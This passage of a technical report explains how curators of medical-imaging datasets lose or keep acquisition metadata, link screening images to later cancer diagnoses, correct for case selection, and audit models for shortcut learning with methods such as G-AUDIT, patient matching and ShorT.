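Many curators convert DICOM files to JPEG or PNG, which are smaller and open on any computer. Conversion keeps the image but loses the DICOM fields, unless the curator exports them to a separate table. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection on Chest Radiography* (2026) used two collections that were no longer in DICOM format. One consisted of TIFF files with personal information blacked out, and the other of PNG files.

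Conversion can also create a shortcut. A DICOM header may include a look-up table, which sets how bright each pixel value appears on the display. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) found that applying these tables made images from different manufacturers more alike. If one hospital applies them before export and another doesn't, their images will differ in contrast, and no remaining metadata field will record the reason.

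Curators often also delete dates, hospital names and serial numbers during de-identification because these can help to identify a patient, but the same fields show whether two images came from the same machine in the same period.

Fields that remain may be blank or wrong. In the X-rays that Selby and colleagues collected from 39 centres in seven countries, the Series Description header field gave the view for only 56.5% of images. In 2.9% of those, it would have led a user to label a side view as frontal.

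Public collections differ widely in what they keep. The table is based on the Meta-CLIP paper by Luo and colleagues, which compares five chest X-ray datasets. RSNA is a pneumonia collection from the Radiological Society of North America, and VinDr is a collection from Vietnam.

| Dataset | Manufacturer | View | Exposure fields | Pixel format or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert Plus | Yes | Yes | Voltage, current, time, exposure, relative exposure | Yes |
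| PadChest | Yes | Yes | Current, time, exposure, relative exposure | Yes |
| MIMIC-CXR-JPG | Yes | Not listed | Voltage, current, time, exposure index, relative exposure | Not listed |
| RSNA | Not listed | Yes | None listed | Yes |
| VinDr | Not listed | Not listed | None listed | Yes |

The comparison covers representative fields, so a dataset may have fields that it doesn't list. For instance, it lists no view field for MIMIC-CXR, yet *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* could select frontal views from that collection. None of the listed fields identifies an individual machine, a date or a ward. With CheXpert Plus, an auditor could compare patients whose X-rays were taken on the same manufacturer's machines at similar settings. VinDr's one listed field, which records whether low pixel values mean black or white, wouldn't allow that comparison.

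A dataset can also include a field but lack its value for many patients. In CT-RATE, the distance from the X-ray source to the detector is available for 47.9% of scans. Matching two patients on this distance requires the value for both, and only 23.5% of pairs in a large sample had it.

### How far can pixels replace the missing fields?

Some acquisition differences can be recovered from the images themselves. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* shows how to do this for contrast and sharpness. The researchers randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR into two groups and altered the contrast or sharpness of one group. None of the patients had any recorded disease, so a network could learn to tell the groups apart only by the alteration. The researchers call such a network a shortcut detective.

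Each detective then had to pass two checks on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, which had collected positive and negative cases at the same hospitals over the same months. On the original images, a detective should do no better than chance, since a better result could mean it was detecting the disease. The AUCs were 0.47 to 0.56. After the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, a detective should separate the classes perfectly, and the detectives did.

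On the open dataset COVIDx, the sharpness detective had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81. On the three collections that medical professionals curated, the AUCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. The researchers also trained diagnostic models on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford images, and tested both on the three curated collections.

| Training data | AUC on its own test set | AUC on the other collections |
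|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

The model with the perfect score was the worse one. Contrast and sharpness may not fully explain its drop in performance, since COVIDx combines several sources that may differ in many other ways. The contrast detective also separated computer-generated X-rays from real ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.05, as informative as 0.95), so filling gaps in a dataset with synthetic images may add a shortcut.

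A detective can show a curator that the diseased and healthy images differ in contrast, but not which machine, hospital or conversion program caused the difference. It also detects only the property it was trained on.

Quality-control software can recover other fields. AutoQC, the free tool that Selby and colleagues built, uses the pixels to check the view, removes lettering and flags poor images for a radiologist. It removed all the lettering from 88.5% of X-rays, and another 8.9% had none to remove. It flagged only 34% of poor-quality images, mainly because it did not detect scratches and missing pixels. When images with those faults were excluded, it flagged all the remaining poor-quality images.

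Recovery tools can rely on shortcuts too. A network the team trained on unaltered X-rays to recognise the frontal view became significantly less accurate when they removed the lettering, so it had evidently relied on it. Another tool might infer a front-to-back view from the tubes and wires of a very ill patient. Its errors would then depend on how ill the patient was, making the recovered field unsafe for an audit. Curators should mark recovered values as estimates and check them against true headers, separately for diseased and healthy patients.

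To train a network to identify which machine produced an image, researchers need images from known machines, as they had in the photoacoustic study. A hospital that has deleted every serial number can at best group images that look alike. The pixels may contain no trace of who ordered the scan or how urgent the request was, so that information has to come from the hospital's records.

### Which fields can curators keep without exposing patients?

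Tube voltage, field strength, slice thickness and kernel reveal very little about who a patient is, so there is seldom a good reason to delete them. Serial numbers, hospital names and exact dates need more care. In the United States, one way to comply with the HIPAA privacy rule is to delete a fixed list of identifiers, which includes device serial numbers and every part of a date except the year. The other is to have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, which can let a dataset keep more metadata. The DICOM standard's de-identification rules include options for keeping the device's identity and altered dates.

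An auditor rarely needs the original values. To compare patients from the same machine, the auditor only needs to know which images share a machine, so the hospital can replace each serial number with a random code and keep the key. Random codes can also replace hospital names, and broad categories such as emergency, intensive care and outpatient can replace ward names.

Curators often shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the time from the scan to a later biopsy or death. But if the shift differs between patients, auditors can't see that a hospital changed its scanner or slice thickness in a particular year. Adding a code for the equipment period, such as "before the software update", restores most of the information an audit needs.

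Fields that are harmless on their own can identify someone in combination. A small hospital may have scanned only one 97-year-old on a particular machine in a given year, and a neighbour who knows about the scan could find the record. Curators can merge the oldest ages into one group and combine machines with very few patients. Free-text fields are the riskiest, since staff can type a name into any of them. It is safer to extract the useful facts, such as the view, into a fixed set of values and delete the text.

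## How are the three kinds of record joined?

Annotations, outcomes and acquisition metadata start out in separate computer systems, often under different patient numbers. To join them, curators have to match each image to the right person and each later diagnosis to the right image. Breast screening is the best example, because programmes invite the same women repeatedly and record many of the cancers that appear later. In the UK, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Cancers that cause symptoms after a normal result but before the next invitation are called interval cancers. They are valuable for an audit because they include disease that the mammogram's readers missed.

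The UK's OPTIMAM database contains over 8 million images from over 660,000 women, according to the Health Research Authority's *OPTIMAM Image Database*. The Royal Surrey NHS Foundation Trust runs it with funding from the charity Cancer Research UK. Sweden has two comparable collections, the Cohort of Screen-Aged Women (CSAW) in Stockholm and the Malmö Breast Imaging database.

### From the hospital archive to a coded record

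Curators first choose the index examination, the one they will test the model on. A woman whose cancer was found in 2018 may also have mammograms from 2012 and 2015, and the choice among them determines whether the images show an obvious tumour, a faint one or none at all. *OPTIMAM Mammography Image Database* (Halling-Brown, Warren and colleagues, 2020) describes software at each site that searches the screening programme's clinical database for women who meet a stated rule, such as a range of dates, and then fetches their images. If several of a woman's examinations qualify, the rule must also specify which one to use. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, chose one at random for each woman in an OPTIMAM extract of about 40,000 women.

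A trusted intermediary can then replace each woman's identity with a study code, or pseudonym, without seeing any medical data. The hospital and the cancer registry each send the intermediary names, birth dates and health-service numbers in numbered rows. The intermediary works out which rows belong to the same person and returns one study code for each person. The hospital and the registry then release their medical data under those codes, so researchers never see names.

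This arrangement varies between real systems. OPTIMAM's lookup tables stay at the site that supplied the images. *Platform enabling population-level imaging and data linkage in Scotland* (Sutherland, Nind and colleagues, 2024) describes three isolated zones. The first stores the original images, the second links de-identified images to other records through encrypted patient identifiers, and researchers work in the third.

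Each patient's code must be the same at every site. Otherwise, a woman screened in Guildford and later diagnosed in Cambridge appears in the data as two people, one healthy and one with cancer. Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, call this error splitting.

Curators also need to copy the permitted header fields to a table before de-identification removes them. OPTIMAM's software does this as it loads each image. The Malmö team keeps the original files behind the hospital's firewall and removes identities only on export, so it can later retrieve a field it overlooked. A header value is worth keeping even when it seems wrong, with any correction stored in a separate column. Goldring and colleagues found 7,134 images with bright areas caused by an implant or other medical device, but the header's implant flag was set in only 40.9% of them. Some of the others may show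 devices that the flag doesn't cover, such as pacemakers.

### Linking images to later cancers

A cancer registry collects the diagnoses made in a region or country. Linking its records to a hospital's is simplest when both use the same personal number, as they do in Sweden. *Development and quality appraisal of a new English breast screening linked data* (Brettschneider, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes ATHENA-M, a dataset that links English screening records to registered cancers and deaths by NHS number. It covers 76 of England's 79 screening centres, but its outcomes are incomplete before 1997, when the NHS number became universal.

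Without a shared number, software compares details such as birth date and postcode, and gives each possible pair of records a score. If a detail agrees in a share m of true pairs and a share u of unrelated pairs, then

agreement adds log₂(m/u)

disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u))

Suppose birth dates agree in 98% of true pairs and 1 in 7,300 unrelated pairs, and postcodes agree in 90% of true pairs and 1 in 10,000 unrelated pairs. A pair that agrees on both details scores about 26. If a woman moved house between the mammogram and the diagnosis, her two records score only about 9.5, and a cutoff of 15 would reject a true match.

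Adding the scores assumes that errors in different details are unrelated. Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources*, note that errors can cluster by hospital, which breaks this assumption. If one hospital's staff often mistype both birth dates and postcodes, its patients' records will go unlinked more often than other patients' records.

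Linkage can also miss cancers when a registry covers only one region. *Interval cancers in the Dutch breast cancer screening programme* estimates that regional linkage missed about 4% of interval cancers, because some women were diagnosed outside the region where they were screened. The Malmö database has the same weakness, since it uses a regional registry.

After linking the records, curators decide which examination each cancer belongs to. Brettschneider and colleagues attached a cancer to a screening visit if it was diagnosed between 7 days before and 100 days after the visit, and classed all other cancers as not found by screening. A cancer that was found by screening but diagnosed 101 days after the visit would therefore be misclassified.

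An audit of a model usually needs a longer window. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* (Cushnan, Young and colleagues, 2023) used 39 months, which covers the three years to the next screening and a short delay. The sample had 26,000 women from two OPTIMAM centres. Screening found cancer in 253 of them at the index examination, another 84 had an interval cancer, and 189 had a cancer found at a later screening within the window. Prevalence was 1.0% counting only the cancers found at the index examination and 2.0% counting all three groups. Women counted as healthy if they had a normal reading at the index examination and a normal mammogram at least 20 months later.

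### Adding the readers' marks

To keep annotation independent, curators send readers images labelled only with the study code. They mix cancers and healthy cases in random order, because a reader who receives only cancers knows every case has something to find.

For OPTIMAM, expert radiologists at the screening sites went back to the images and drew a rectangle around each lesion, according to Cancer Research Horizons, which licenses the data. All 8,675 marked cases involve a cancer or a benign lesion, and none of the 424,339 cases classed as normal is marked. The rectangles show where a known lesion is, but not whether a blinded reader would have found it.

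Many cancers have no marks. Halling-Brown and colleagues reported that readers had marked about 60% of the cancers found at screening. Cancer Research Horizons lists a larger database, with marks for 7,160 of 15,404 malignant cases, or 46%. It lists marks for only 83 of the database's 2,860 interval cancers, or 3%. An audit restricted to marked cases would therefore cover almost exclusively cancers that human readers had already found.

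Each mark must refer to one exact image. A screening visit normally produces four images, two views of each breast, but Goldring and colleagues counted the images of 39,890 women and found that 2,294 had more, some because staff had repeated a poor image. OPTIMAM also keeps both the processed image that radiologists read and the unprocessed version. A rectangle stored under "left breast, 2018" could therefore belong to any of several files, so curators should store it under the unique identifier that DICOM gives each image. If de-identification changes that identifier, they must also change it in the table of marks. The table should also include the image's width and height, because a rectangle measured in pixels will be in the wrong place if someone resizes the image.

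Curators shift the dates last, after linking the records and assigning any equipment-period codes, and they have to move the registry's dates by the same number of days as the hospital's. If a 

woman's mammogram was on 1 March 2015 and her diagnosis on 10 September 2016, moving both back 43 days gives 17 January 2015 and 29 July 2016, which are still 559 days apart. Moving only the mammogram would make the gap 602 days. For a cancer near the end of the 39-month window, the same mistake could change a positive case to a negative one.

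### How do the three databases compare?

OPTIMAM organises its records by woman and screening episode. Each episode has its images, and the images' header fields are in a searchable index. Some tables store clinical and pathological information, such as biopsy results, surgery and tumour grade, and others store the readers' marks. OPTIMAM also records which cases it has shared with which company. Cushnan and colleagues used this record to exclude women whose images the model's developer already had.

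CSAW links DICOM metadata, diagnoses from a cancer register and pixel-level outlines of tumours from one centre. An outline follows the tumour's edge, so it shows its size and shape more accurately than a rectangle does. The Malmö database is smaller, but it also includes women who came to the clinic with symptoms.

| | OPTIMAM | CSAW | Malmö |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 660,000 women | Almost 1.2 million examinations | 104,791 women, 451,054 examinations |
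| Who is included | Women with cancer and a large sample of others, from several UK sites | Women aged 40–74 in the Stockholm region's programme | Everyone examined at one clinic, 2004–2020 |
| Source of later cancers | Screening programme's database | Cancer register | Regional cancer registry |
| Readers' marks | Rectangles, for some cancers | Pixel-level outlines, for some cancers | Planned when the team first described the database |
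| Equipment | Several manufacturers, mostly Hologic | Hologic only | Several manufacturers |

An auditor can't use CSAW to test whether a model relies on the manufacturer, because all of CSAW's images come from one manufacturer's machines. OPTIMAM allows the test, but the smaller manufacturer groups limit its precision. In Goldring and colleagues' extract, 71% of the studies came from Hologic machines, 21% from Siemens and 7% from GE.

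### What happens when one site loses links?

Cancer Research Horizons defines a normal OPTIMAM case as one that is not classified as malignant, benign or an interval cancer. A woman whose interval cancer never reaches the database is therefore listed as normal. Doidge and Harron warn more generally that if people without a linked record are assumed to be free of disease, every missed link becomes a false negative in the labels.

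Suppose two sites screen 50,000 women each, and 500 women at each site have cancer. Site A links every cancer, but site B misses 40% and lists those 200 women as healthy. The recorded prevalence is then 1.0% at site A and 0.6% at site B, although the true rate is 1.0% at both. Site A supplies 62.5% of the recorded cancers but 49.9% of the women recorded as healthy. As with the unevenly recorded deaths described earlier, the site predicts the label, and a model that detects only the site has an AUC of 0.56.

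Comparing women within each site removes that advantage but doesn't correct the labels. The effect of the wrong labels depends on which cancers are missing. A screening unit usually knows about the cancers it finds, but it learns of later ones from other hospitals or a registry. Suppose each site's 500 cancers include 300 found at screening and 200 found later, and site B has no record of the later ones. A model flags 90% of the cancers found at screening and 35% of the later ones.

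| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| True cancers | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded cancers | 500 | 300 |
| Recorded cancers the model flags | 340 | 270 |
| Measured sensitivity | 68% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 68% | 68% |

The model appears far better at the site with worse records. At site B, the 70 later cancers it flagged early also count as false alarms.

The 40% loss is deliberately severe. Bohensky, Jolley and colleagues (2010), in *Data Linkage*, cite a review in which linkage found between 74% and 98% of true matches. But uneven losses are common, and 13 of 14 studies that compared hospitals or regions found that linkage quality varied between them.

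In breast screening, a low rate of interval cancers could result from better screening or from missing records. Bennett, Sellars and Moss (2011), in *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme*, found 2.91 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened between 1997 and 2003, with regional rates from 2.28 to 3.79. Some regional offices did not routinely exchange data with their cancer registry in the early years. Three regions had significantly lower rates in the first year than in the last, and incomplete data exchange was among the reasons given. The West Midlands, where data exchange was well established, was among the regions with higher rates.

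OPTIMAM's coverage has also differed between sites. In January 2023, *Enabling AI research, development and validation using the OPTIMAM mammography imaging database* (Ward, Warren and colleagues, 2023) listed interval cancers from six collection sites and all other types of case from eight. If the other two sites had not yet supplied their interval cancers, some women listed as normal there had cancer. An auditor should leave such sites out of any analysis that depends on interval cancers.

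Missed links can also be more common in some patient groups than in others. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* used data from children's intensive care to test the method England used to link hospital records. The method missed 4.1% of true matches and made false matches at a rate of 0.2%, and errors were more common for ethnic minority patients. If a dataset uses such links to identify disease, ethnicity will predict the recorded label even where true disease rates are equal across ethnic groups.

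### Which checks find a missing link?

One way to check the links is to take a random sample and confirm that both records in each pair belong to the same person. This finds false links but not missed ones, because a missed link leaves no pair to examine.

Curators could instead check a random sample of women recorded as healthy. At site B, the 200 missed cancers are spread among 49,700 such women, so a sample of 500 would contain about two of them and would have a 13% chance of containing none. Curators would also need a source other than the original records, which lack these cancers.

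Counting cancers by site works much better for a loss of this size. If 500 cancers are expected, the standard deviation from chance is about √500, or 22, so Site B's 300 recorded cancers are about nine standard deviations below the expected number. The test is much weaker at a small site with 1,000 women and 10 expected cancers, where a count of 6 could easily occur by chance.

Brettschneider and colleagues compared their numbers of screenings, recalls and cancers with the screening centres' official returns. These returns come from the same screening software as the dataset, so the comparison can reveal records lost during extraction but not cancers that were never reported to the centre. Finding those requires the registry's count of cancers among the women the centre screened.

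Another check is to take women already known to have cancer, such as 100 from each site's treatment records, and see how many the linkage finds. In the example, it would find all 100 at site A and about 60 at site B. The table adapts Doidge and Harron's list of techniques to an imaging dataset.

| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read a random sample of links | Links to the wrong person | All missed links |
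| Look for impossible sequences, such as a mammogram after death | Some links to the wrong person | False links with plausible dates |
| Link women already known to have cancer, by site | The share of links each site loses | Losses among women unlike those tested |
| Compare cancer counts by site and year with an outside source | Large losses at one site | Missed and false links that cancel out |
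| Compare missing or invalid identifiers by site | Sites likely to lose links | The number of links lost |

### How do curators correct for the way they chose cases?

A perfectly linked dataset can still mislead if its curators chose some women more often than others. OPTIMAM's original three sites contributed all cancers found at screening from 2012 onwards. They also contributed data on every woman screened in 2014, but on only a random 25% of the women screened in 2012, 2013 and 2015. This saves storage, but it makes the year of the mammogram predict cancer in the dataset.

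Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year, of whom 200 have cancer. Under this rule, the database receives all 200 cancers from each year, 2014 and 2015, but 19,800 healthy women from 2014 and only 4,950 from 2015. Half of the cancers come from 2015, compared with 20% of the healthy women, so a model that recognises only the year has an AUC of 0.65 for cancer. If the site updated its image-processing software at the start of 2015, the look of the new software's images would become a shortcut for predicting cancer.

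As in the earlier correction for selective testing, the auditor weights each woman by one divided by her chance of inclusion. The healthy women from 2015 get a weight of 4 and everyone else a weight of 1, which restores 19,800 healthy women in each year. Weighting again costs some precision. For weights w, the effective number of cases is

(Σw)² / Σw²

which gives 15,840 for the 24,750 healthy women in the example.

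Weights matter most for figures that depend on how common the disease is. Goldring and colleagues deliberately chose an extract with many cancers, in which 20% of the women had cancer. If a model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in a set like this, 80% of the women it flagged would have cancer. At a prevalence of 1%, only 14% of them would.

The mix of cancers can also bias a comparison between a model and radiologists. Cushnan and colleagues note that a dataset with too many interval or next-round cancers favours the model, because the original readers had passed those mammograms as normal, while one with too many cancers found at screening favours the readers. The weights therefore have to reflect when a woman's cancer was found as well as whether she had one.

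Curators who search radiology reports for cases can use the same correction. If they take every woman whose report recommends further tests and a random 10% of the rest, weighting the two groups by 1 and 10 restores the original mix. If they take none of the rest, weighting can't correct the sample, and most interval cancers will be missing because the reports on the preceding mammograms were usually normal.

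Selection can also happen after a dataset is released. The study in *Convolutional Networks and Transformers for Mammography Classification* began with 59,311 OPTIMAM images from Hologic machines. If a woman had cancer, the researchers discarded any of her images that no reader had marked, which left 15,945 images. Many of the discarded images may have shown a healthy breast, but discarding them also removed any unmarked tumours. If readers tend to mark the clearest tumours, the remaining cancers are easier to detect than average, and a test on them will overstate sensitivity.

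An auditor could try to correct this by weighting the marked cases, so that each of the 83 marked interval-cancer cases in OPTIMAM represents about 34 cases. The weighting is valid only if the readers chose the 83 at random, or if the curators recorded what made a case more likely to be marked.

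## Which tests can be run on the joined data, and what have they found?

Auditors can start testing once curators have joined the records and noted each case's chance of inclusion. The simplest tests use only the dataset, so they can run before anyone has trained a model. To compare a model's errors among similar patients, an auditor also needs the model's output for each image. Tests that examine how the network processes an image require access to its internal values, and some require retraining it many times.

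### Auditing the dataset before a model exists

An attribute such as the camera or the hospital can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and a network can detect it in the image. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, measures how strongly the attribute is linked to the label, which Drenkow and colleagues call utility, and how easily it can be recognised in the image, which they call detectability.

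Both measures use mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an attribute A and a label Y, the utility is

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose half of a set of skin lesions are malignant, so the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If one camera took 63% of the malignant images and 37% of the benign ones, knowing the camera leaves 0.95 bits, and the utility is 0.05. That sounds negligible, but a model that recognised only the camera would have an AUC of 0.63. The link is about as strong as the one at which the photoacoustic models described earlier began to use the device.

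To measure detectability, the auditor trains a network to predict the attribute A from the image, then calculates MI(A;Â), where Â is the network's prediction. The auditor divides the dataset into several parts and predicts each part with a network trained on the others, so that every image is included in the measurement. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust their measures for the number of categories, because an attribute with many categories can match another variable well by chance.

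The attribute network might predict the attribute from signs of the disease. For example, if malignant lesions are more common in older patients, the network could predict age by recognising malignancy, even if the image has no other trace of age. To prevent this, the auditor trains one network on malignant images and another on benign ones. If the label is a collider, as a radiologist's reading can be, the auditor should instead train a single network on all the images, for the reason given earlier.

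An auditor who isn't sure which case applies can use both methods. Drenkow and colleagues applied both to 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled by whether the doctor's wording stigmatised the patient, and got similar results. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex, which an audit limited to demographic attributes would have missed.

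Their image audit used ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images. The task was to separate malignant from benign lesions, and they left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
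| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height of a picture can reveal which camera or clinic produced it, though it is not a sign of cancer. The researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions before the test, so the network must have recognised the original height from other traces. Age predicts malignancy almost as well as height does, but it is much harder to detect. Skin colour is fairly easy to detect but does not help a model predict malignancy in this collection. The model could still be less accurate on dark skin, for example if it was trained on few such images.

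The networks' F1, a common accuracy score, was higher for sex (0.736) than for image width (0.510), largely because sex has two possible answers and width has many. Detectability accounts for this difference and ranks width far above sex.

Utility doesn't directly measure how much accuracy a model could lose, so Drenkow and colleagues estimate a worst case by adding an artificial mark, such as a watermark, to the images. At first the mark matches the label perfectly. They then reverse it in a random share of images to reduce its utility, and train a model at each level of utility. They compare each model's AUC on images with the same pattern as its training data to its AUC on images where the mark always contradicts the label. At the utility measured for year, height and width, the AUC fell by about 0.2.

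A real loss would probably be smaller, because the mark is perfectly detectable and a link between camera and disease is more likely to disappear at a new hospital than to reverse completely. The 0.2 is therefore a rough ceiling for each attribute on its own, but a model could combine several traces of the same clinic.

The researchers also audited 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. The dataset represented the missing temperature with a negative number, which made it easy for a model to detect. Whether staff take a measurement can depend on how ill the patient is, so auditors should treat missing values as attributes too.

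Drenkow and colleagues say that G-AUDIT would automatically detect known shortcuts such as chest drains, which researchers originally found by inspecting images, but it can do this only if the dataset records drains. High utility and detectability show only that a model could benefit from using an attribute, so the auditor still has to test a particular model to find out whether it relies on that attribute.

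### Comparing similar patients

In a stratified test, the auditor calculates the AUC separately for each stratum, such as all the images from one scanner. Each further variable divides the cases again, so ten yes-or-no variables can create 1,024 strata, most of which would contain few or no diseased patients. Matching avoids this problem by pairing each diseased patient with a healthy patient who is as similar as possible on all the variables together.

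The hip-fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues is still the clearest example of matching. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, taken on 12 machines between 2008 and 2016. Software that read the radiologists' reports labeled only 3% of the images as fractures. The researchers took a network already trained on everyday photographs and used the numbers it computed internally for each X-ray to predict fracture, five facts about the patient and 14 facts about how the hospital handled the case.

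Fracture and all 19 other variables could be predicted better than chance. Some of the variables were easier to predict than fracture, which had an AUC of 0.78. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Of the 19 variables, 15 were significantly associated with fracture, so a model could use them as shortcuts to predict it.

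To find out how much the fracture model depended on these variables, the researchers matched patients by Gower's distance, which averages the differences between two patients over all the variables. The difference in a numerical variable is divided by that variable's range, and the difference in a categorical variable is 0 if the categories match and 1 if they don't. Suppose ages in the data span 100 years, and two patients differ in age by 10 years, were scanned on the same machine, and came from different departments. Their distance is (0.1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.37. The researchers paired each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with the closest unused image without a fracture.

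| Test images | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Fractures and randomly chosen others | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 416 | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The random selection is a control, and it shows that shrinking the test set and raising the share of fractures from 3% to 50% did not by themselves change the AUC much. The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have kept a slight ability to recognise fractures.

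The table doesn't show how much each variable contributed. Matching patients on pain and falls also evened out the odds of fracture between the two main scanners, before the researchers had matched on scanner. They suggest that hospitals send patients with different symptoms to different machines. Part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore come from the scanners.

Matching makes patients without fractures resemble those with them, but a model that recognises a broken bone should still be able to separate the two groups. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model that William Gale and colleagues had developed at the University of Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both with randomly chosen patients and with fully matched ones. The test was less strict because the Adelaide data had fewer variables for matching, but it shows that a hip-fracture model need not depend on those variables.

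Several differences may explain why the New York model did so much worse. It was trained on only 572 fracture images, and the researchers shrank each whole X-ray to 299 pixels across, which may have blurred fine fracture lines. Gale's team had about twice as many training images, a higher share of fractures and partly hand-checked labels. They cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 pixels. Cropping removed the edges of the film, where lettering and other traces of the hospital often appear.

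### Does a network use everything it stores?

Before a network gives its score, it converts the image into a list of numbers, often several hundred. An auditor can freeze the network and train a small model, called a probe, to predict an attribute from this list. The auditor has to test the probe on images it was not fitted to, because with 768 numbers per image and about 1,500 training images, a linear probe can usually separate even two randomly assigned groups perfectly.

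A successful probe shows that the network stores the attribute, but not that the output depends on it. Suppose the list has only two numbers, one that follows the amount of fluid around the lungs and another that follows the patient's age. If the last layer calculates

score = 3 × fluid + 0 × age

a probe can recover the age, although age has no effect on the score.

Researchers at University College London and Google developed a test called ShorT, described in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, to check whether a model uses the information it stores about a patient, such as age, to make its predictions. They started with a network that detects fluid around the lungs. A probe could estimate patients' ages from the network with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained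 to predict age. The model's error rates in detecting fluid also varied with patients' ages, but the stored age information may not have caused that variation.

The researchers therefore trained the network to predict age as well as fluid, and varied how the age task affected the layers that both tasks shared. Positive settings made the network store more information about age, and negative settings made it discard some. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, then measured how well a probe could recover age from each model and how much the model's true and false positive rates changed with age. If these rates change less with age in models that store less information about age, that information is probably contributing to the inequality.

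The researchers repeated the test on altered versions of the fluid dataset, on a model for enlarged hearts and on a skin model that recognises acne. In the table, a positive correlation means that models that store more about the attribute have more unequal error rates. The original figures for age have the opposite sign because the researchers measured the probe's error, which falls as the model stores more about age. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real link.

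| Model | Attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, stronger link with age | Age | 0.67 | Below 0.001 |
| Fluid, balanced for age | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | Below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The best evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use the information it stores comes from fluid models. A probe could recover age from them about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. But performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in models trained on the balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the data with the stronger link, which a probe alone could not have shown.

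The acne result is harder to interpret. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network stored age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade. Changing how much age the network stored had no significant effect, so the researchers concluded that something other than a shortcut probably caused the inequality. But the correlation of 0.18 is nearly as large as the 0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original fluid data. Each figure comes from roughly a hundred models, so the difference could easily be chance. The results for the strengthened fluid data and for enlarged hearts are much firmer.

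ShorT can also miss shortcuts. The researchers count an attribute as a shortcut only if it makes error rates less equal across groups without considerably improving performance, so a feature that causes errors equally often in every group would go undetected. The test also requires retraining, so a hospital that has bought a finished model can't run it, although the developer can. For enlarged hearts, retraining also produced some models that were as accurate as the original and had more equal error rates.

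*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that leaves the audited model unchanged. It needs two other models, one trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced for an attribute such as sex, and one trained to predict sex. The auditor divides the images into regions and ranks them by their importance to each model. If the rankings for the audited model and the sex model are similar, even after allowing for what both share with the ranking for the balanced model, the audited model may be using sex. The researchers tried this on chest X-rays and brain scans, and found that the correlations varied with how strongly sex and disease were associated in the training data. They describe the evidence as correlational, and the same region can be important to two models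 for different reasons.

### Where do the methods disagree?

*SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) describes free software with more than 20 ways of detecting shortcuts, including probes, clustering and comparisons of error rates. The researchers compared 13 that need only a network's internal numbers, the recorded attributes and the labels. They first tested 12 of these on artificial data, leaving out one that needs two attributes at once. When the groups in the data didn't differ, three detectors still reported a shortcut every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to report one gave no false alarms.

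They then tested seven networks on CheXpert images and four on MIMIC-CXR images. The table shows how many detectors gave a positive result for each attribute, with and without the three that always do.

| Attribute | CheXpert, of 13 | CheXpert, of 10 | MIMIC-CXR, of 13 | MIMIC-CXR, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Age | 6–7 | 3–4 | 5 | 2 |
| Race | 6–7 | 3–4 | 5 | 2 |

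No MIMIC-CXR vote count reaches seven, even though a probe on one of the MIMIC-CXR networks recovered sex almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.990. Counting votes can hide clear evidence because it gives a reliable detector with a strong result the same weight as one that flags everything.

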